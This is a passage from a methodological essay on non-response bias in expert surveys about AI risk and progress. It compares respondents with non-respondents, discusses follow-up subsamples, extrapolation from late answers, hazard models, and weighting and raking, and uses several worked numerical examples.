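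The first form divides a trait's share among those who answered by its share among those who did not. The second divides the response rate of people with the trait by the overall rate of 15%, so a figure of 69% for highly cited researchers means that about 10% of them answered. If k is the first ratio and r is the overall response rate, the second ratio is k ÷ (1 − r + r × k). In the second form, women's 66% becomes about 70% and industry's 61% becomes 65%. In the first form, the figure for highly cited researchers becomes 65% and Asia's becomes 82%. The shortfalls of women, industry staff and highly cited researchers were therefore about the same size.

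The table compares the three surveys. Unless otherwise noted in the cell, each number is the share of respondents with a trait divided by the share of non-respondents with it, so 1 means no difference.

| | ESPAI 2016 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.54 | 0.8–0.9 | 0.66 |
| Asia | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Industry | not compared | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Citations | 0.61 (ratio of mean citations) | 0.73 (ratio of mean h-index) | 0.65 (people with 1,000 or more) |

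These ratios are less exact than they look. Women made up roughly 7% and 10% of the two 2023 samples, so the figure of 0.66 would be based on fewer than 100 women, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.

In 2023, the groups affected by these imbalances gave similar answers about extremely bad outcomes. Academics and industry staff both gave such outcomes a median probability of 5%, though industry staff were slightly more hopeful about extremely good ones (12.75% against 10%). Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of all respondents, so including more highly cited researchers would hardly have changed the overall figure.

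Experience made more difference. The share fell to 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51.4% with at least ten and 48.0% with at least twenty. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect, which fits the citation figures better than these. The resulting bias is probably small, though. If people with at least twenty years' experience were 10% of respondents but 15% of everyone invited, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall share by about half a percentage point.

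Being based or educated in Asia is the only trait with reasonable evidence of a link to both response rates and forecasts. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 10%, compared with 5% among Europeans and North Americans. They supplied about 39% of the forecasts with a known region. If they answered at 84% of the base rate, they made up about 46% of the people invited, and the published date is around ten months too late. This assumes that the "people in Asia" in the response comparison are much the same group as the people who studied there, which may be only roughly true.

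### Smaller groups and other subjects

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi study to set research priorities for AI forecasting. A Delphi study collects opinions over several rounds and shows participants a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Of the 32 experts invited, six answered at first and nine more after a reminder, for a response rate of 47%.

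| Employer | Took part | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| University | 5 | 7 |
| Government | 2 | 0 |
| Industry | 4 | 4 |
| Nonprofit | 4 | 6 |

Differences of two or three people between employers mean very little. Publication history differed more clearly, as five of the 15 participants had never published on the subject, while all 17 non-participants had. If chance alone had decided who took part, all five unpublished experts would have been among the participants only about 1.5% of the time, though this figure deserves less weight because the pattern was noticed afterwards. The five were building forecasting platforms such as prediction markets. They might naturally rate such tools highly, which could plausibly affect the study's ranking of methods.

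The non-participants also had more citations, with a median of 2,088 against 1,195 for the ten participants who had published. The two groups' h-indexes were close. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think self-selection probably affected their results but regard the participants as broadly representative of the people they invited. The sample is too small to confirm or refute that view.

These comparisons don't explain why people answer. Steinert and Ruggeri (2020), in *Who are our experts?*, propose four influences: how closely the topic matches a person's expertise, how much they value being treated as an expert, how confident they are about making authoritative statements, and how much time they have. For example, a doctoral student might feel flattered by an invitation that a famous professor finds tiresome.

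Steinert and Ruggeri tested the model on a survey about the fairness of trials held after armed conflicts. Of 415 scholars, 85 took part, 41 wrote back to say they didn't know enough, and 289 never replied. The predicted chance of taking part was 49% for a scholar who had written about the trial in question, 29% for one who had written about the country's politics at the time, and 13% for one whose work was only loosely related. Other things being equal, the predicted chance was 13% for men and 7% for women. Highly cited scholars were somewhat less likely to answer, though this result disappeared in some versions of the analysis. All these estimates have wide margins of error, and Steinert and Ruggeri could not measure the motives directly. Women's lower rate, for instance, could reflect less spare time or more reluctance to claim expertise.

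The strong effect of a matching topic helps a survey about trials, because the people who know most are the most likely to answer. In a survey about AI risk, the same effect could bias the results, because a researcher who writes about human extinction matches the topic closely and is probably also more worried about it than most colleagues.

The most consistent pattern across these studies is that heavily cited researchers answer less often. Women also answered less often in every study that checked, though the 2019 gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Asian researchers were modestly underrepresented in all three author surveys. Response rates among industry researchers showed no consistent pattern. Organisers of a new survey of AI authors can expect too few heavily cited researchers and too few women, but neither shortage seems to change the main results much.

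### Asking people who had refused

Public records, such as staff pages, don't show what researchers think about extinction or how much time they have spent thinking about it. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave human extinction from AI a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. To learn non-respondents' opinions, organisers have to persuade some of them to answer after all.

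In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried to compare those who answered their survey with those who did not. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups when AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the result would be. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 (31%) responded. The response rate was 65% among attendees of two AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had hosted, 49% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, 29% among the 100 most-cited AI authors and 10% among members of a Greek professional association.

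In this survey, the group figures alone show that both response rates and answers differed between groups. The AGI conference-goers were 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who responded, and they gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 24%, compared with 6% in the Greek association. Weighting each group by the number invited gives an overall mean of about 12%, compared with the published 18%.

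Müller and Bostrom suspected a different bias: that people who found the whole idea unlikely or confused would not reply, even though the invitation urged them to. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, was one example. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he told them. He considered talk of imminent superintelligence misguided and thought that even writing such a questionnaire was a waste of time. A comparison of public traits would have recorded him as a senior philosopher but missed that he refused because of his opinion on the question the survey asked.

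So the organisers picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. They left out the AGI group, which they thought already leaned the other way, and the Greek association, where they couldn't tell who had answered. Three people replied. The two highly cited authors gave an average date of 2025 for a 50% chance of such AI, 25 years before their group's median. The philosophy attendee's date was later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

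### Following up a random subsample

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz described how to turn such a follow-up into a proper estimate. The organisers invite everyone and see who answers. They then draw a random subsample of the people who didn't, and pursue it with much more effort than they could afford for the whole list. If everyone in the subsample answers, its mean is an unbiased estimate of the non-respondents' mean, because only chance decided whom the organisers pursued. With n₁ people who answered at first and n₂ who did not,

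**estimate = (n₁ × first respondents' mean + n₂ × subsample's mean) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)**

Suppose 1,000 people are invited and 150 answer, with a mean of 9%. The organisers then choose 100 of the other 850 at random and eventually get an answer from all of them, with a mean of 6%. Each of these 100 represents 8.5 of the people who did not answer at first, so the estimate for the whole group is (150 × 9 + 850 × 6) ÷ 1,000, or 6.45%. Pooling the 250 answers without weighting them would give 7.8%, which is much too high because the people who answered at first would make up 60% of the sample but only 15% of those invited.

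The disadvantage is a wider margin of error. When the organisers have invited everyone on the list, the standard error is roughly the non-respondents' share times the standard deviation of their answers, divided by the square root of the subsample's size. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 0.85 × 15 ÷ 10, or about 1.3 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 9%. The first 150 answers alone would have given an interval of similar width, but centred on the wrong value.

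The method depends on getting nearly everyone in the subsample to answer. If only 60 of the 100 do, the other 40 represent 340 of the original 1,000 people, whose views remain unknown. Any difference between the people in the subsample who answered and those who did not then biases the estimate by 0.34 times that difference. This multiplier is much smaller than 0.85, the share who did not answer at first, but some bias may remain.

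Three answers from 28 people fall much further short of what the method needs. In the two groups that Müller and Bostrom followed up, about 62% of the people invited had not answered, and the follow-up reduced the share whose opinions were unknown to about 55%. The three who answered after a personal email were presumably among the less determined refusers, a group unlikely to have included Dreyfus.

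The numbers are also too noisy. Among the most-cited authors, the standard deviation of the 50% date was 110 years, so the average of two randomly chosen people would have a standard error of nearly 80 years. Even if all 28 people had answered, the margin of error on the share of non-respondents holding a given view would have been about 18 percentage points, if the true share was near half. The published averages also left out anyone who ticked "never", so a follow-up that reached these firmest sceptics could have left the mean date unchanged.

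### Fewer people or more effort

Critics of large email surveys propose inviting fewer researchers and working much harder to get each of them to answer. Grace and colleagues defend ESPAI's 15% response rate as normal for a survey of its size. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which larger lists had lower rates and the expected rate for a list of more than 20,000 people was about 10%. They add that they found no evidence of strong bias in their comparisons.

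The first of these points explains the low rate but doesn't answer the critics. If long lists get lower response rates, that is a reason to try a short one. The comparisons are a better reply, though they can only cover traits that someone can look up. Another defence is that ESPAI's design required many participants. The survey asked about 39 tasks, but each participant forecast only four, so each task received around 250 estimates. With 300 participants, each task would have received about 30.

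For a single headline question, the critics' arithmetic favours a small survey with a high response rate. Suppose organisers invited 500 randomly chosen authors and got 300 answers. If respondents and non-respondents differed by three points, the bias would be 1.2 points, compared with about 2.6 at ESPAI's response rate. Sampling error would rise from 0.3 points to roughly 0.9, but the typical total error would still be much smaller, at about 1.5 points instead of 2.6. The small survey would lose this advantage only if its gap doubled to about six points, which could happen if the people who still didn't answer were also the most unusual.

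Reaching 60% would be difficult. The 2016 ESPAI contacted less than a tenth as many people as the 2023 survey, and only 21% responded, so a short list is not enough by itself. Müller and Bostrom got their highest response rates from people who had attended their own conferences, but familiarity with the organisers is itself a source of bias. Larger payments might help more, although ESPAI's earlier offer of $100 drew a disappointing response. Paying the 2023 survey's 2,778 respondents $50 each would have cost about $139,000, enough to pay 300 people more than $460 each.

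Organisers could combine the two designs. They could run the large survey for the detailed questions, then draw a few hundred non-respondents at random and spend heavily on getting their answers to the two or three most important questions, by telephone or in person at a conference if necessary. Since a shorter questionnaire may change people's answers, a random group of the original respondents should get the short version too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that the pool of AI experts is small and that clumsy elicitation could tire them and put them off future studies. A follow-up of 300 people would at least avoid contacting the other 15,000 again.

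## Why early answers can differ from the final group

Following up non-respondents is expensive, so organisers often use the order in which answers arrived to estimate what non-respondents think. If the first few hundred respondents are more worried about AI than the last few hundred, this may suggest, but does not prove, that the people who never answered are less worried still. Order also matters to anyone who sees results before a survey closes, because an average published after the first week describes only the people who had answered by then.

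### Four reasons for a drift

Suppose respondents in the first week of a survey give an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 12%, and those in the second week give it 7%. There are at least four possible explanations for these figures.

The people most interested in the subject may have answered first. A researcher who worries about AI might open the survey the evening it arrives, while an indifferent colleague waits for the third reminder. Free time also affects how soon people answer, and those with more of it aren't necessarily more worried. A doctoral student with a free afternoon might answer before a laboratory head who cares much more about the subject.

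The organisers may have invited some groups before others. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly forecasting survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its first invitation list held 1,773 experts, and the organisers extended it to 4,013 to get enough participants (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Computer scientists made up 26% of the first list but 18% of the full one, so an average from the first list alone would have come from a different mix of people. The panel's sample of the US public also changed after the first invitations, when the organisers sought out Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school because too few of them had answered.

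Early and late respondents may have been offered different terms. In the 2023 ESPAI, everyone who answered before 15 October was in the payment pilot, which offered $50 to only half the people in it. Later, everyone was offered $50. An early average would therefore have included some people willing to answer without payment, and a later one would have included more people who wanted the money.

Expert opinion may also have changed while the survey was open. Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months. At a steady pace, the date would have moved about three months during the nine days that the 2023 survey was open to most people, and about a year and a half during the seven weeks of the 2022 survey. But opinion probably moves in jumps after events like the launch of ChatGPT, so it would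 change very little during most surveys and a lot during one that happened to be open at the time of such an event.

| Cause | What it looks like in the data | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Keen or less busy people answer first | Answers change with the number of days since each person's invitation | Fast and slow answers that arrive on the same date |
| Some groups get invitations first | The mix of employers, countries or fields changes as new groups join | Early and late answers within one group |
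| Terms change between batches | Response rates, and perhaps answers, jump among people with the new terms | People who got different terms at random on the same day |
| The world changes | Answers shift on one date, however long people have had the invitation | Equally fast answers from before and after the event |

Researchers can't separate these causes using the date of an answer, because that date is the invitation date plus the number of days the person took to respond. When people are all invited on the same day, as most ESPAI participants were, slower people always answer after more news has come out, and no statistical method can separate the effect of the news from the effect of being slow to respond. Among them, someone who answered on 22 October was a week slower than someone who answered on the 15th, had seen another week of AI news, and had received up to three reminders.

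### A survey that closed as the news broke

For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) asked graduate students and postdocs how AI was affecting their work and career plans. The form was open from 17 September to 8 October 2026, and 268 people filled it in. Almost all of them had answered by 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

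Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9% said that the probability of their staying in academic mathematics had decreased "over the last couple of months". The release can't have distorted this figure much. For example, if ten of the answers came after it, the share among the other 256 must be between 68.8% and 72.7%, whatever those ten people said. But readers may mistake this September figure for a description of opinion after the release, about which it contains almost no information. Brandenberger and colleagues warn about this.

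Even if a hundred people had answered in the last two days, a comparison of answers from before and after the release would have been hard to interpret. The form spread through departmental mailing lists, word of mouth and conference group chats, so late answers may have come from different departments. News can also change who answers. A student who had ignored the form for two weeks might have filled it in on 7 October because the release upset them. The phrase "the last couple of months" in the question would also have covered a different period for someone who answered three weeks later.

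### The continuum of resistance

The continuum of resistance is the idea that invited people can be placed on a line from most to least willing to take part. Some answer the first email, some need one reminder and some need four. On this view, non-respondents are people who would have needed even more. If this is right, late respondents resemble non-respondents more than early respondents do, and organisers can estimate the missing answers from how answers change between early and late respondents.

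Armstrong and Overton (1977), in *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys*, tested three ways of doing this. Each divides the answers into waves, where a wave is the set of answers that follow one mailing or reminder. The simplest method assumes that non-respondents have the same average as the last wave. The "last respondent" method draws a straight line through the averages of two waves, placing each average at the middle of its wave, and extends the line to the last answer received. With A₁ and A₂ for the two averages, and X₁ and X₂ for the total number of answers by the end of each wave, this gives

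**last respondent = A₂ + (A₂ − A₁) × (X₂ − X₁) ÷ X₂**

The "projected respondent" method extends the same line further, to the middle of the group that did not answer. The formula is the same except that X₃ − X₁ replaces X₂ − X₁, where X₃ is the total including that group.

To test these methods, Armstrong and Overton collected published mail surveys with three waves and used the first two to predict the third. On 63 questions where the third wave differed clearly, the trend correctly predicted the direction 89% of the time. Across 112 questions, the average error was 3.7% of the true figure without extrapolation and 2.6% with the last respondent method.

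Nearly all of this gain came from 53 questions on which three judges had expected a bias and answers shifted in the expected direction between the first two waves. The error fell from 4.8% to 2.7% for those questions and from 2.7% to 2.5% for the rest. The judges mainly reasoned that people interested in a subject answer surveys about it more readily. By that reasoning, extrapolation is more defensible for an ESPAI question about human extinction than for one about when AI will fold laundry.

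The main weakness of this evidence is that people in the third wave did answer. Predicting their answers shows that the trend among respondents tends to continue, but not that it extends to people who never reply. Armstrong and Overton found that the methods worked equally well in surveys with final response rates of about 60% and about 92%, but a 15% response rate is far below that range.

One of the surveys they used, A. L. Finkner's study of peach growers in North Carolina, allows a stricter test because the number of fruit trees was known for every grower. Of the 3,116 growers, 41% answered one of three mailings. The average was 456 trees in the first wave, 382 in the second and 340 in the third. Growers who never answered averaged 290, continuing the decline. The average was 385 for all respondents and 329 for all growers. Assuming that non-respondents matched the last wave gives an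 estimate of 358 for all growers, which removes just under half the error.

Other tests have been less favourable. Armstrong and Overton report that Robert Ford and Hans Zeisel found in 1949 that extrapolation by date of answer was invalid. Armstrong and Overton's own data on trends within a single wave covered only nine questions, and the prediction was wrong for three. In 1995 the sociologists I-Fen Lin and Nora Cate Schaeffer used a Wisconsin survey of parents about child support, because court records also covered the parents who hadn't taken part. They compared the continuum with a rival model in which people who refuse resemble those who first refused but later agreed, and people whom interviewers never reach resemble those who were hard to reach. Neither model estimated the bias well. Later tests, many in surveys about alcohol and drugs, have given mixed results.

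The rival model, in which people who refuse a survey differ from those who answer late, is a useful caution for surveys about AI. Hubert Dreyfus refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because he thought it was biased, not because he needed another reminder. We can therefore learn little about people like him from professors who answer late because they are busy.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, except for the total of 2,778 answers and the 15% response rate, which match the 2023 ESPAI. Suppose the answers about an extremely bad outcome came in three waves.

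| Wave | Answers | Mean of the wave | Mean of all answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the invitation | 1,200 | 12% | 12.0% |
| After the first reminder | 900 | 9% | 10.7% |
| After later reminders | 678 | 7% | 9.8% |

An organiser can first check whether the trend would have predicted the third wave. The last respondent formula gives 9 + (9 − 12) × 900 ÷ 2,100, or 7.7%, which is fairly close to the actual 7%. If the other 85% of invited people also had a mean of 7%, the mean for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 9.8 + 0.85 × 7, or 7.4%.

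Everything then depends on the assumption about non-respondents, as the next table shows.

| Assumption about non-respondents | Their mean | Mean of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| They match the last wave | 7% | 7.4% |
| They match the last respondent on a line through waves two and three | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| They match respondents as a whole | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| They match the first wave | 12% | 11.7% |
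| They are much less worried than the last wave | 3% | 4.0% |
| The line continues to the middle of the non-respondents | −13.8% | impossible |

The fourth assumption could be true. If the most worried researchers divide into those who answer at once and those who consider surveys about AI risk a waste of time, the second group could be as worried as the first wave.

In the last row, the low response rate means that the projected respondent method uses a line based on waves covering only 15% of the people invited. The method then extends that line to a point more than halfway through the whole list. Armstrong and Overton added a rule that predictions must be above zero, but they never needed it for their own surveys. With a 15% response rate, an organiser would do better to use the first two assumptions as a rough sensitivity check and publish the results for several values in the table.

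### Why a flat trend proves little

When few people respond, finding the same answers early and late is weak evidence against participation bias, even if none of the other three causes applies.

In the earlier hypothetical survey, half the invited researchers are worried, with a mean answer of 11%, and half are relaxed, with a mean of 5%, so the true mean is 8%. If each worried researcher who hasn't answered yet has a 2% chance of answering on any given day, and each relaxed one has a 1% chance, then two-thirds of the first day's answers come from worried people, and the mean of that day's answers is 9.0%. After nine days, about 17% of the worried and 9% of the relaxed have answered, so most people in both groups still haven't. On the ninth day, 65% of the answers come from worried people, and the mean of that day's answers is 8.9%.

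The survey is therefore wrong by almost a full point, although its answers have drifted by only a tenth of a point. Assuming that non-respondents match the people who answered on the last day would correct almost none of the error. Early answers differ clearly from late ones only if some group is so eager that most of its members answer in the first few days, leaving few to answer later. A clear trend is therefore good evidence that groups differ in their willingness to respond, once other causes have been ruled out. Finding no trend is only weak evidence against such a difference unless the response rate is high.

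### What AI surveys have reported

No survey about AI appears to have published its early and late answers separately. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents in the 2023 ESPAI, but not fast respondents with slow ones. They put the anonymised answers online, so other researchers could compare early answers with late ones if the files include dates. Müller and Bostrom's three late replies come closest to a published result, but they are too few to show a trend.

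LEAP's preliminary and published figures allow a rougher comparison. Its first survey asked participants to forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The preliminary averages, from 361 participants, were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. Murphy and colleagues published expert averages of 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate. None of the three differed from its preliminary figure by more than about two points.

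This stability is reassuring for anyone who quoted the preliminary figures, but it doesn't show that early and late participants agreed. The published sample has only 339 experts, counting everyone who completed at least one of the first three surveys. The preliminary group must therefore have included people whom the published sample leaves out, so it can't be just the first part of that sample. The published averages are also weighted. Changes in who was included and how their answers were weighted could have hidden a difference between early and late participants, or created a small one where none existed.

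### Modelling the time to response

The organisers know the day on which each person answered, and splitting the answers into two or three waves discards some of that information. A hazard model uses all of it to estimate the hazard, which is the probability that a person who hasn't answered yet will answer on a given day.

To fit a simple version, the analyst makes one row of data for each person for each day the survey is open, and stops adding rows once the person answers. Someone who answers on the third day has three rows, marked no, no and yes. Someone who never answers a nine-day survey has nine rows, all marked no. For a survey like ESPAI this comes to roughly 150,000 rows, which is no trouble for ordinary statistical software. The analyst then runs a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes:

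**log-odds of answering today = effect of days since invitation + effect of date + effect of reminders + effect of payment offer + effects of known traits**

The known traits can be anything the organisers can look up for everyone, such as country, citations or employer. For instance, the model estimates whether industry staff answer more slowly than academics when both have had the same reminders. It also predicts each person's chance of answering before the survey closes, which is one minus the product of their daily chances of not answering. A person with a constant hazard of 2% a day has a 17% chance (1 − 0.98⁹) of answering within nine days.

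The next step is to compare the opinions of respondents with high and low predicted chances of answering. If those who were predicted to be unlikely to answer gave lower probabilities of extinction than the others did, the survey's mean is probably too high. The organisers could then give more weight to these unlikely respondents.

The model can't include opinion as a predictor, so it misses any non-ignorable non-response. It also treats everyone who hasn't answered as someone who eventually would. Analysts can add a group whose hazard is always zero, to represent people like Dreyfus. But when a survey closes after nine days, they can barely tell from the data who will never answer and who is very slow, so the estimated size of that group would depend largely on their assumptions.

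The model also cannot separate the effect of the date from the effect of days since invitation if everyone was invited at once. Separating them requires inviting people on different dates.

### Inviting people in random order

Suppose organisers put 6,000 authors in random order and invite 2,000 on each of 1, 8 and 15 October. Each batch gets the same offer and reminder schedule, and has 14 days to answer. On 10 October an AI company releases a startling new model.

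The organisers measure the effect of the news by comparing answers from the first week of batch one with answers from the first week of batch three. Both sets come from people who answered within a week, and the batches were chosen at random, so a difference beyond sampling error would be due to the news or to something else that changed in those two weeks. They measure the effect of slowness by comparing answers from different batches that arrived on the same date. On 12 October, people in batch one have had the invitation for 11 days and people in batch two for four, but both have seen the same news. The organisers can also test different payments by assigning them at random within each batch.

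This design can't show whether the news changed people's minds or changed who chose to answer. To find out, the organisers would have to ask the earlier respondents the same questions again. The design also needs many respondents to detect a small difference. If 200 people answered in each first week, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the two means would have to differ by about three points to stand out from chance.

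Armstrong and Overton describe another design, which they call concurrent waves. The organisers send the same questionnaire on the same day to several random groups, but vary the inducements widely so that the response rates differ. They look at how the average answer changes as the response rate rises, and extend that trend to 100%. Because every group gets the survey at the same time, news affects them all alike, and the organisers don't have to wait for later waves.

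Armstrong and Overton found no study that had tried this. The 2023 ESPAI payment pilot came close, but it lasted only four days. A larger version could offer four groups $0, $50, $150 and $400 respectively. If the average answer stayed the same while the response rate rose from 8% to 40%, that would be much better evidence than a flat trend over time. It still wouldn't show what the remaining 60% think, and people who respond to money may differ from those who would respond to some other appeal.

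### Deciding in advance when to stop

A running average that seems to have settled is a poor reason to close a survey, because each answer has less effect on the average as more come in. After 2,778 answers with a mean of 9.8%, one more answer of 100% raises the mean by only 0.03 points. In the invented example, the running mean fell by 1.3 points and then by 0.9, which might look like the start of convergence, but the mean of the last wave was still two points below that of the wave before it. The means of separate waves show much more clearly whether late respondents differ.

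Closing a survey after a fixed number of answers has a different fault, since it keeps only the people who answer fastest. If the organisers in the example had stopped at 1,200 answers, they would have published 12%.

A better rule is for the organisers to give each invited person the same number of days and the same reminders, and to write this down before sending the first invitation. ESPAI's closing date came close to this, although the pilot groups had 13 days and an extra reminder while everyone else had nine. Grace and colleagues publicly registered their 2023 survey and its planned analysis in advance, and a registration like this could include a stopping rule.

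The rule should also cover major news. If organisers extend the survey to capture the reaction, or close it early to avoid one, they can influence the result after seeing some of it. They can instead keep to the planned date and publish the number of answers and the average for each week, whatever happens. Readers can then compare answers before and after any event they consider important, and organisers don't have to decide mid-survey which announcements count as major. Anyone who releases preliminary figures should also say how many people had been invited by then, which groups they came from, and how many reminders were still to come.

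## Weighting the answers to match the people invited

After a survey closes, the organisers can't change who answered, but they can change how much each answer counts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists among other groups. People with more than 20 years' experience were 57% of the economists on their list but only 26% of those who took part. Counting each of their answers about 2.2 times, and everyone else's about 0.58 times, restores them to 57%. These multipliers are weights, and the weighted average is

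**weighted mean = sum of (weight × answer) ÷ sum of weights**

The weighted median is the answer at which the sum of the weights, added from the lowest answer up, reaches half the total weight.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a few characteristics that are linked both to answering and to opinion.
2. Look them up for all respondents, and for everyone else invited or a random sample of them.
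3. Estimate each person's response propensity from the characteristics, or set group totals for the weighted answers to match.
4. Compute a weight for each respondent.
5. Trim the largest weights.
6. Recalculate the results, and publish them with and without the weights.

### Choosing the characteristics

Weighting on a characteristic that has no link to opinion can't correct a bias, but it can still do harm. Little and Vartivarian (2005) worked out the effects of weighting with and without such a link in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*

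| | Weak link to opinion | Strong link to opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak link to answering** | Almost no effect | Same bias, better precision |
| **Strong link to answering** | Same bias, worse precision | Less bias, better precision |

They conclude that a weighting variable's link to opinion matters more than its link to whether people answer. Organisers can easily focus on the link to answering, because comparing respondents with non-respondents first shows them who answered less often. If left-handed researchers answered half as often as others but held the same views, weighting on handedness would correct their under-representation without reducing bias, and it would make the estimate noisier.

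Little and Vartivarian also warn that weighting can increase bias. Suppose a survey has too few experienced researchers, which raises its mean by one point, and too few company staff, which lowers it by one point. The two errors cancel, so the raw mean is correct. Weighting on experience alone would correct only the first error and make the mean one point too low.

The analyst also needs the same facts about people who never answered. Haziza and Beaumont (2017), in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, say the correction's success depends on having such information and on how powerful it is. The analyst therefore can't use some of the most useful characteristics, such as how much thought a researcher has given to human extinction, because only respondents report them.

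### From response propensities to weights

The most direct method gives each respondent a weight of one divided by their estimated response propensity:

**inverse-propensity weight = 1 ÷ estimated chance of answering**

A doctoral student with a 30% chance of answering gets a weight of 3.3, which means the student's answer represents 3.3 similar people on the invitation list. The head of a laboratory with a 5% chance of answering gets a weight of 20.

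Analysts usually estimate these chances with a logistic regression on everyone invited. If each invited person appears once on a single list, the correct weight is 1 ÷ p, where p is the estimated chance. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), which describes a weighting package from Meta, gives the formula as (1 − p) ÷ p because the package compares the respondents with a separate file describing the whole target population, so respondents can appear twice.

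Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, used this method on a large scale. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to rate research ideas written by AI models, and analysed ratings from 6,749 scientists. They knew each invited person's field, years in academia, yearly publications, yearly citations and earlier use of AI. They fitted a separate regression in each field, so that the effect of seniority on whether people answered, for example, could differ between biology and social science. Weighting left their main findings essentially unchanged.

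That is good evidence against a distortion from those five characteristics. But most of the findings they checked were relationships, such as scientists' preference for ideas that resemble their own. A relationship can hold among both eager and reluctant scientists even when their average ratings differ, so the check is less informative about averages.

Post-stratification is a simpler version that needs no regression. The analyst sorts everyone invited into cells, such as "experienced and based in Europe", and gives each respondent

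**post-stratification weight = people invited in the cell ÷ people who answered in the cell**

A respondent's weight is one divided by the response rate in their cell. If 400 experienced people receive an invitation and 20 answer, each respondent gets a weight of 20.

Both methods assume that non-response is ignorable given the chosen characteristics, meaning that within each cell, the people who answered hold the same views, on average, as those who didn't. Every kind of person must also have some chance of answering, because weighting can't supply the views of a group in which nobody answered. Analysts can look for empty cells, but they can't check whether respondents and non-respondents hold the same views, because nobody collected the non-respondents' opinions. Grace and colleagues acknowledged about the first ESPAI that data on measured traits can't rule out bias from unmeasured ones.

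Organisers who invited some groups more heavily than others may also need a base weight, equal to one divided by the chance of being invited. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) describes the usual procedure of applying base weights, then correcting for non-response within cells, then adjusting to known totals. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) shows how base weights alone can mislead, using the example of telephone surveys that interview one adult per household. Weighting by the number of adults gives people in large households too much influence, because it corrects for their smaller chance of being selected but not for the fact that interviewers find somebody at home more often in large households.

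### One pass of raking by hand

Each added characteristic multiplies the number of cells. Three levels of experience, three regions, two genders and three citation bands make 54 cells, which is too many for a survey with 69 respondents. Cells can be empty in larger samples too. Little and Vartivarian ran simulations with only ten cells and at least 400 people sampled, and in one setting they had to discard 134 simulated samples because a cell had no respondents.

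Raking avoids this by matching the total for each characteristic separately. The analyst post-stratifies on the first characteristic, then on the second, and repeats the cycle until the weights barely change. *Bayes-raking* (2019) traces the method to a 1940 paper by Deming and Stephan, and *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) describes it as the standard choice of many public pollsters.

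Suppose 100 economists answer a survey. Of these, 26 have more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of everyone invited, and 35 work in North America, compared with 55% of everyone invited. These percentages come from Karger and colleagues, but the split into four groups below is invented.

| Group | People | Weighted total after matching experience | Weighted total after matching region | Weight per person |
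|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, North America | 8 | 17.5 | 29.0 | 3.63 |
| Experienced, elsewhere | 18 | 39.5 | 26.6 | 1.48 |
| Less experienced, North America | 27 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 0.96 |
| Less experienced, elsewhere | 47 | 27.3 | 18.4 | 0.39 |

The first adjustment multiplies the experienced groups by 57 ÷ 26, or 2.19, and the others by 43 ÷ 74, or 0.58. Experience now matches, but North Americans total 33.2 instead of 55. The second adjustment multiplies North Americans by 55 ÷ 33.2, or 1.66, and everyone else by 45 ÷ 66.8, or 0.67. Region now matches, but the experienced total has fallen to 55.6. A second pass brings that total within 0.01 of 57. The final weights are 3.72 for experienced North Americans, 1.51 for experienced people elsewhere, 0.93 for other North Americans and 0.38 for everyone else.

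Pollsters often rake because a census gives them only the separate totals. Organisers who have looked up everyone on their list know the size of every cell, and rake only because some cells have too few respondents. Raking ignores those sizes and assumes that experience and region each multiply the chance of answering by a fixed amount. If experienced North Americans were less likely to answer than this assumption implies, the weighted survey would still under-represent them, even with both totals matched. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against using raked weights to describe a subgroup when a method that uses the full cells is available.

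### Trimming and the loss of precision

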